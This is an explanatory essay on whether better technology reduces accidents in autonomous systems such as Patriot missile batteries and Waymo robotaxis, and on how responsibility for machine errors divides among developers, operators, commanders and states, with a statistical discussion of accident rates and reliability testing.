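# Whether Better Technology Reduces Accidents in Autonomous Systems, and Who Is Responsible for Machine Errors

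## Faults, failures, accidents and the kinds of responsibility

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, senses, decides and acts on a task without a person making each decision. Examples include self-driving cars, some drones and missile-defence batteries. Related decision-support systems recommend or rank options, but a person formally makes the choice. Both kinds of system have become far more capable but still make errors that kill people. Engineers also lack a settled way to show beforehand that an autonomous system will behave well, a problem known as assurance, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes as unresolved.

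The two questions are whether better technology reduces accidents and who is responsible for the machine errors that remain. A machine error is any wrong output or action by the system, whether its cause lies in design, data, software or use. A failure from 1991 shows how the two questions are connected, and most of the terms used to discuss them apply well to it.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

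On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, according to *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1991). A battery of Patriot missiles, the Army's air-defence system, was guarding the nearby air base. It had been running for more than 100 hours and never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

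After a Patriot's radar first detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only a small region of airspace around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's velocity and the time since the last detection. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless string of digits, much as one third is in decimal, and the Patriot's 24-bit registers cut the string short. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, puts the resulting error at about 2⁻²⁰ of the true value, or one part in a million. Over 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error grows to 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

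GAO calculated how far the range gate would drift:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the distance in the last row closer to 575 metres. This doesn't change the outcome, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours.

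Skeel noticed a gap in this account. Tracking depends on the difference between two clock readings. If both readings are low by one part in a million, so is their difference, and an error of that size is harmless. The flaw became dangerous when programmers partly upgraded the code, which was some 20 years old, to cope with fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate reading from a more accurate one, so the clock's whole accumulated error passed into the result.

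The Army knew part of this beforehand. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours. It wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how many hours that meant. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February.

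### From fault to accident

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues offer definitions as a minimum consensus among engineers. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. It is dormant until it produces an error, and active from then on. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is an event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service.

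At Dhahran, the fault was the shortened constant together with the half-installed routine. The error was the wrong elapsed time and the resulting misplaced gate. It was present within the first hour, but after eight hours the battery could still have tracked a Scud. The failure came when a missile arrived and the battery searched for it in the wrong part of the sky.

An *accident* also requires harm. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines accidents with autonomous weapons as failures that result in unintended and harmful outcomes for humans. If the Scud had landed in empty desert, the battery would have failed in the same way, but there would have been no accident. Dhahran fits the definition a little awkwardly, since an enemy missile caused the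 deaths and the Patriot only failed to stop it. The Patriot shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003 fit it clearly. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, cites them as a warning about highly automated weapons.

Avižienis and colleagues count a system as failing when it breaks its specification, but also when it obeys a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. The Patriot's designers built it to move around Europe, run for a few hours at one site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. Drift after 20 hours was hardly a defect for that job, but it was fatal in the job the Army gave the system in Saudi Arabia.

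Investigators who recognise only the narrower kind of failure will tend to clear the software and blame the crew. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

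### Reliability, safety and accident rates

Reliability is the probability that a system meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Engineers have often assumed that a sufficiently reliable system will be safe.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show that an accident can happen without any component failing. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and generated spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the program shut the engines down, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not allowed for how they would interact. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, concludes more generally that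 safety is a property of the whole system, including its human operators and its surroundings, and that no one can establish it by inspecting parts.

Safety can also exist without reliability. An operator who ignores a prescribed procedure because following it would cause an explosion is, by the definition, unreliable. A Patriot battery that never fires is no danger to friendly pilots, but it is useless as a weapon and leaves the soldiers below exposed to missiles. Anyone who calls a system safe therefore has to say which harm they mean. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make the same point about risk in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences, and a likelihood is meaningless until the event is specified. An air-defence battery presents at least two hazards, a missile that gets through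 and a friendly aircraft shot down, and a change that makes the battery quicker to fire may reduce the first while increasing the second.

A lower accident rate also doesn't always mean fewer accidents. The rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an accident could occur. Suppose a fleet of self-driving taxis drives 10 million miles a year and has 10 accidents. New software halves the rate, the company expands, and the fleet now drives 40 million miles a year. It will have about 20 accidents a year, twice as many as before. Someone who quotes only the rate or only the number of accidents can make the software look very good or very bad.

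Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of two organisations using the rate, calculated for a particular activity over a common period of operation. This is sound, but the measure of exposure has to suit the failure. For the Patriot's clock, the relevant measure was hours since the last restart. Ten batteries that are each restarted after eight hours can run for a total of 80 hours without losing a Scud to this fault, while one battery that runs continuously for 80 hours will be unable to track any Scud that arrives after about the twentieth hour.

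New technology does not always lower the accident rate, at least at first. Leveson reports that when airliners acquired fly-by-wire controls and electronic cockpit displays, their accident rates rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes.

### Degrees of automation

Machines vary in how far they act by themselves. At the low end, a machine makes a recommendation and a person approves or rejects it. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms. It suggests diagnoses and investigations but leaves the decision to the clinician.

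With more autonomy, the machine proceeds unless a person intervenes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as having "automated operations" with a human override. With still more autonomy, the machine selects targets and acts alone. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), militaries have for decades fielded weapons that can do this under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun that defends warships and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack.

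Most fielded systems are best described as partly automated, because the degree of automation usually varies by function. At Dhahran, people chose where to put the battery, how long to run it and what class of object it should intercept, but the computer placed the range gate with no one checking. The crew's power to overrule the computer did not help against a missile that the computer was not tracking.

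The degree of automation can also change with a setting. The Patriot's control station allowed either manual or automated command of the interceptors, and MIT Technology Review reported that the 40 US batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq ran with a high degree of automation. Even when a weapon picks its own target, somebody has chosen the area and period in which it does so.

UNIDIR adopts a common definition of autonomous weapons as robots that, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention, but warns that this definition may be too narrow. If advisory software has already shaped the choice of target before launch, a person's formal approval may not be much of a decision.

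### Kinds of responsibility, and who bears them

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another.

*Causal responsibility* concerns what brought about the harm, and a cause need not be something that can be blamed. A shortened binary number, for example, helped cause the deaths at Dhahran. *Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame. An official might deserve it for knowing that a missile battery loses accuracy by the hour but sending its crew a warning that gives no figure. *Civil liability* is a duty to compensate. A carmaker may owe damages to a pedestrian injured by its self-driving car because the braking software was defective. *Criminal responsibility* exposes a person to punishment and usually requires *mens rea*, a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. A commander who orders a strike knowing that the software has marked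 civilians as the target could therefore be prosecuted for a war crime. *State responsibility* is a state's liability under international law for wrongful acts attributable to it. A state whose drone unlawfully destroys another country's hospital owes reparation even if no court convicts a soldier.

Someone can be responsible for an event in one sense but not in another. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was clearly responsible in the causal sense. But according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, and it blamed a faulty transponder, the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Some philosophers fear that for certain harms no person will meet the conditions for responsibility, a possibility known as the responsibility gap.

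More often, several parties could be held responsible. At Dhahran the *developers* were Raytheon, which designed the software, and the Project Office, which managed the changes. Ding treats contractors like Raytheon, and the procurement officials who hire them, as a major part of his explanation of military software accidents. The *deploying organisation* was the Army, which kept a mobile system in fixed positions and presumed that no one would run it long enough for the error to matter. Accounts differ on why the correction arrived a day late. Army officials told GAO that wartime transport took time, while Ding writes that specialists gave the upgrade low priority because they discounted the possibility of such long runs. A shortage of aircraft would excuse the delay more than a bad assumption would.

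The *operators* left the battery on for over 100 hours, but no one had told them what the limit was. The *commanders* played a less visible part. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, which led to the discovery of the drift.

A *regulator* approves systems for use, and can come to rely on that approval instead of checking whether they are safe. Leveson repeats a story about the head of the US aviation regulator, who was asked how he could still think the DC-10's baggage door was safe after it had failed in two accidents. He replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it." Weapons have no comparable civil licensing authority, and Americans for Responsible Innovation want a certification step before the military awards a contract. Finally, the *state* answers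 to other states for what its forces do. The soldiers killed at Dhahran were American, so no other government had a claim to bring over the software.

### Why a better record leaves responsibility open

If a new system saves more lives than it takes, there is a strong argument that people were right to introduce it, despite the remaining deaths. That argument does not cover the decisions people make afterwards, so responsibility for those decisions still matters as the technology improves. Even if Patriots had stopped every other Scud of the war, the message of 21 February would still have lacked a figure for how many hours of running were too many, and a restart would still have taken only 90 seconds.

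An accident rate describes many uses together, whereas responsibility for a particular harm depends on what particular people knew and could have done about it. A lower rate therefore does not show that nobody is responsible for the accidents that remain. If a new system cuts deaths from 100 a year to 60, some of the 60 may be people who would have survived under the old system, and their families can reasonably ask whether anyone knew of the fault. Accidents may also become more numerous because the system is used more, with nobody at fault in any of them.

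Causation can be uncertain even when the fault is clear. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock would have given the soldiers at Dhahran only a chance of an interception. This makes it less certain how far the software caused the deaths, but it matters much less to whether the Army should have told its crews to restart their batteries.

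## Measuring whether accidents have fallen

An accident rate and a measure of exposure together give the number of accidents to expect:

expected accidents = accidents per million miles × millions of miles

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated both the incident rate and the mileage of self-driving vehicles in the United States. Companies reported 537 incidents involving injury or property damage to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, or 0.58 of its earlier level. But estimated mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, or 3.3 times its earlier level, so the number of incidents nearly doubled (0.58 × 3.3 ≈ 1.9). To hold the number steady, the companies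 would have had to cut the rate by about 70 per cent.

The mileage is a rough estimate, because no federal rule requires companies to report it. Mengesha and colleagues took the cumulative mileage of Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, and scaled it up using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. The 2025 rate would be about 7.5 using 68 per cent alone and about 4.4 using 49 per cent, both below the 2024 rate.

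A change in the reporting rules is a bigger problem. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that companies had to report any physical contact until 16 June 2025, when NHTSA set minimum levels of damage closer to those for police reports. If the true rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 incidents in 2025 under the old rule, some 740 more than the companies reported. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78 per cent of the crashes they reviewed from before 2025 were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, so a stricter threshold for half the year could explain much of the apparent improvement. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 91 per cent probability that exposure rose while the rate fell, but they assumed that the incident counts were accurate to within a factor of about 1.1, which makes little allowance for a change of definition.

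Counts taken from news reports are even weaker. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 in a database built from media coverage. That is about a seventh of the number companies reported to NHTSA in 2024 alone.

### Waymo and human drivers

The best evidence that an autonomous system reduces accidents comes from Waymo, which publishes its mileage by city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study Kusano and colleagues did for the company, covers 56.7 million miles with no one behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crash rates for 11 types of crash with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

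An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh and colleagues used a different method. They started with 977 separate incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with a human driving, or without a real crash, which left 736 with usable narratives. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

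Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use. Police had recorded about 900,000 crash involvements for the human drivers in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes causing injury was 81 per cent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 per cent.

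Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer.

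The newest figures come from Waymo itself, which reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95 per cent figure is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. If the benchmark is exact, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of between about 85 and 99 per cent.

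Insurance claims also suggest that accidents have fallen, and they do not depend on the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that produced nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same regions. Jang explains that an insurer would hesitate to extrapolate from this because each software release changes the Waymo driver at once, whereas human drivers as a population change slowly. A claims rate taken over several years therefore averages in software versions that are no longer in use.

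None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer. Waymo and its competitor Cruise both ran the same broad kind of technology in San Francisco, but Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found Waymo's crash rate below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

### How the comparison can go wrong

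Reporting thresholds have misled people in both directions. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, repeated a finding that self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as conventional cars but were never at fault. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report damage of any amount, while human drivers usually had to report only damage above $1,000, and often didn't. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of property-damage crashes are not reported to the police.

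Teoh and colleagues tried to deal with both problems by asking what a reasonable person would report, and they describe the result as conservative. Their own check makes this less certain. The records show some police involvement in 16 per cent of the incidents they rejected, 42 per cent of the maybes and 68 per cent of the clear cases, which comes to about 180 incidents, more than the 159 they counted. Police attendance doesn't always lead to a crash report, so 180 may be too many. But even if Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 0.36 of the human rate.

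Estimates of the human benchmark differ widely. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries, which raises its figure by nearly half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. Each choice is defensible. Waymo's weighting is fairer if its cars spend their time on unusually dangerous streets, but it makes the result depend on a model of how dangerous those streets are. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90 per cent on Waymo's figures and about 76 per cent on those of Teoh and colleagues.

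The choice of human drivers also affects the comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a car can beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a city will mostly care about the average, since those are the drivers the taxis would replace, but a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a stricter comparison. The insurance analysis partly provided one by also comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven cars that had modern safety aids. Waymo's advantage shrank only slightly, to 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury.

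Driverless crashes look milder partly because some of the cars are empty and have no passengers to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect for automated driving systems (ADS) from several companies. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the comparison crashes of human-driven cars, 28 per cent of all driverless crashes, and 44 per cent of driverless crashes with passengers aboard. Empty vehicles therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between the human-driven and overall driverless rates.

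Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose. Empty trips between fares don't reduce a passenger's risk. For the public, having fewer people exposed to crashes is a real benefit, unless the empty trips add traffic. At the institute's rates, a driverless fleet would increase the total number of crashes if it drove more than about 3.2 miles for every human mile it replaced (4.06 ÷ 1.28).

Companies also write the accounts that researchers classify. Jang had a language model read these accounts and compared its answers with separately recorded data on where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same descriptions. Tow records can also mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated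 car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, because operators collect a car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. It stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, and by this account nothing did. This rule matches police data, which also omit untouched vehicles, but it suits Waymo's vehicles poorly because their typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place. Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as Waymo's failures to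 stop for school buses.

Deaths are too rare to support many conclusions yet. The institute's study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have only about 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as deadly would have a one-in-three chance of having none. At the human rate, the 271 million miles to June 2026 would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its three crashes in that category could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. Over those 271 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes only about once in 400 tries, and three or fewer about once in seven.

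### Different crashes as well as fewer

Waymo's injury crashes appear to differ from those of human drivers in their mix as well as their number. The table compares the number expected under Waymo's benchmark with the number that occurred over 271.3 million miles. The totals are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Share of human total | Share of Waymo total |
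|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 7% | 1% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 6% | 5% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,024 | about 183 | | |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by nearly half, but they make up a far larger share of the crashes that remain. The Waymo is usually the car in front. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

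Jang looked for the same pattern without using mileage, so the analysis could include every company that reports to NHTSA. It compares each crash type's share of these companies' crashes with its share in a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which incidents counted as reportable and how Jang weighted the human sample. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. This second result is less certain because the federal data contain no independent record of that crash type against which to check the language model's classifications.

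In rear-end collisions serious enough to involve injury, a tow or an airbag, the automated car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by automated cars could explain part of this imbalance. Jang found little sign of it, as automated cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact. But a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when it is hit, so abrupt braking remains a possible explanation. The institute's rate comparison is more reassuring. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, though the interval for that ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

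When the mix of crashes changes, a safety measure that suits human drivers may do little for the crashes that remain. A single percentage can also hide a type of crash that has not improved. The institute's study recorded three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That interval is too wide to show whether Waymo was much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. The later, larger dataset, with nine injury crashes where 65 were expected, suggests that it is much safer.

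### Airliners

Commercial aviation has a much longer record. Analysts usually calculate its accident rate per flight, because fatal accidents cluster around take-off and landing, and a rate per mile would make long-haul aircraft look safer than they are. In its annual accident statistics, Airbus sorts jets into four generations: the early jets, jets with more capable autopilots, jets with electronic displays and flight-management computers, and fly-by-wire jets whose computers keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before, and the rate for the last two is well below one per million flights.

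This is compatible with Leveson's report that accident rates rose when fly-by-wire and electronic displays arrived, because the two claims cover different periods. The Airbus A320, which introduced fly-by-wire with computer-enforced limits to airliners, entered service in 1988 and had three fatal crashes by January 1992, when the fleet was still small. The rate fell as airlines gained experience and the number of flights grew, so a regulator judging the aircraft in 1992 would have reached a very different conclusion from one judging it 20 years later.

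Comparing generations of jets is also an imperfect test of the technology, because newer jets tend to fly for richer airlines, from better-equipped airports, with crews who trained later. Airbus, which built its modern range around fly-by-wire, has a commercial interest in crediting the aircraft. The long decline in accidents is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to cockpit automation and how much to everything else that made flying safer.

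### Could machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

A similar claim about weapons has strongly influenced the debate over banning them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It also feels no fear or anger, may have better sensors than a soldier, and can combine information from many sources more quickly. Arkin expects such machines to behave better than people do in combat, though not perfectly. The United States made a related case to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its examples include munitions that disable themselves and software that helps commanders see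 where civilians are.

Human error is common in war. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they believe to be combatants. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four figures moving on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one girl and wounded four. Friendly fire accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

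These cases support Arkin on one point, since fear and expectation plainly shaped what the soldiers in Kunar thought they saw. They are weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. In Uruzgan province in 2010, helicopters attacked a convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching drone video had reported children in the group, but the drone's crew did not tell the troops on the ground. A machine would have received the analysts' report directly only if someone had connected it to them, and a machine relying on the crew's account would have repeated the crew's mistake.

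One of CNA's examples of human fallibility began with a machine error. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the track, and the system fired automatically within seconds, killing the pilot.

The human record can also improve. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, spent more time establishing what normal civilian activity looked like, and left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure. It caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. A new weapon should have to outperform soldiers working under those procedures, just as a driverless car should have to outperform a recent car with modern safety aids.

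CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. This is the right test, but militaries do not publish the necessary figures in a form that allows the comparison. "About half of civilian casualties" is a share of the harm. Calculating an error rate requires the number of times soldiers decided whether to fire, including the times they correctly held back, and the equivalent number for autonomous weapons.

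Even if error rates were available for both autonomous weapons and soldiers, comparing them would be fair only if both faced similar decisions. CNA suggests introducing autonomous weapons first in settings such as underwater warfare and air defence, where civilians are few or easy to identify. This is a sensible precaution, but it would give the weapons a low error rate for reasons unrelated to their judgement. Suppose a naval weapon makes one wrong engagement in 1,000 and infantry in a crowded town make ten in 1,000. The weapon's rate is a tenth of the soldiers', but a commander could infer almost nothing from it about how the weapon would perform in the town.

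## Showing that a rare failure is rare enough

Crash rates like Waymo's are available only after a system has been in use for years. Anyone who must approve a system before then may have little more than a series of tests without a failure, and must decide how much confidence those tests justify.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes such a clean run unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of p at which the chance falls to 5 per cent, and rule out anything higher with 95 per cent confidence:

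(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

If software that classifies vehicles as military or civilian makes no errors in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that rate, an army that used the software on 1,000 targets would expect one error on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

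The upper bound is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). For the classifier this is 3,000/4,000, which leaves a one-in-four chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 targets. A commander told that it made no errors in 3,000 tests would probably expect a lower chance of error.

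Also, only trials in which an error could occur count toward the bound on that error. If 300 of the 3,000 tests showed civilian vehicles, the software had only 300 opportunities to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, and the bound on that error is one in 100. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a similar problem in self-driving cars. A log may record that a car's safety monitor made a mistake without recording whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene. They found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to allow for the missing detail.

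### Millions of miles and billions of hours

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier, a company would need 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Other questions need even more driving:

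| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

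The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. A very safe fleet can fail even the first test. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, and a fleet with a tenth of their death rate would still have about a 26 per cent chance of failing by having at least one death.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove autonomous cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million driverless miles, but it did so while running a taxi service, so the evidence came after the decision to let the cars onto the road.

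Aviation sets a much harder target for each critical system on a civil airliner, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a system that meets it would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system running continuously.

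In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

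Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from their formula. A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without failure, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. Strong prior knowledge could shorten the test, but nearly all the support for the claim would then have to come from that knowledge. For example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure must essentially have believed the million-hour figure at the start.

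Such systems may still be safe. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have proved extremely reliable in service, such as the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know beforehand which products will be this reliable.

### Why corrections help less and less

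Engineers count failures and correct the faults that caused them, so a system should improve as testing continues. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Once engineers have removed them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one brings a smaller benefit.

The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams, who in 1984 published an analysis of faults in nine large IBM software products. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that Adams could relate failures to machine usage because IBM charged customers by usage and so had records of it. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, and fewer than 2 per cent caused failures more often than once in five years.

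A fault that causes an average of one failure per 5,000 years of operation is almost irrelevant to someone with one computer, but across 10,000 computers it will cause about two failures a year. Correcting the fault may also introduce a new one. Adams concluded that after software had been in use for a long time, a typical customer should deal with most defects when they caused trouble instead of installing every correction in advance. This advice is reasonable for an office computer but less suitable for a missile battery, where the first failure may kill people. A careless correction can also kill people, as the Patriot's half-installed clock routine shows.

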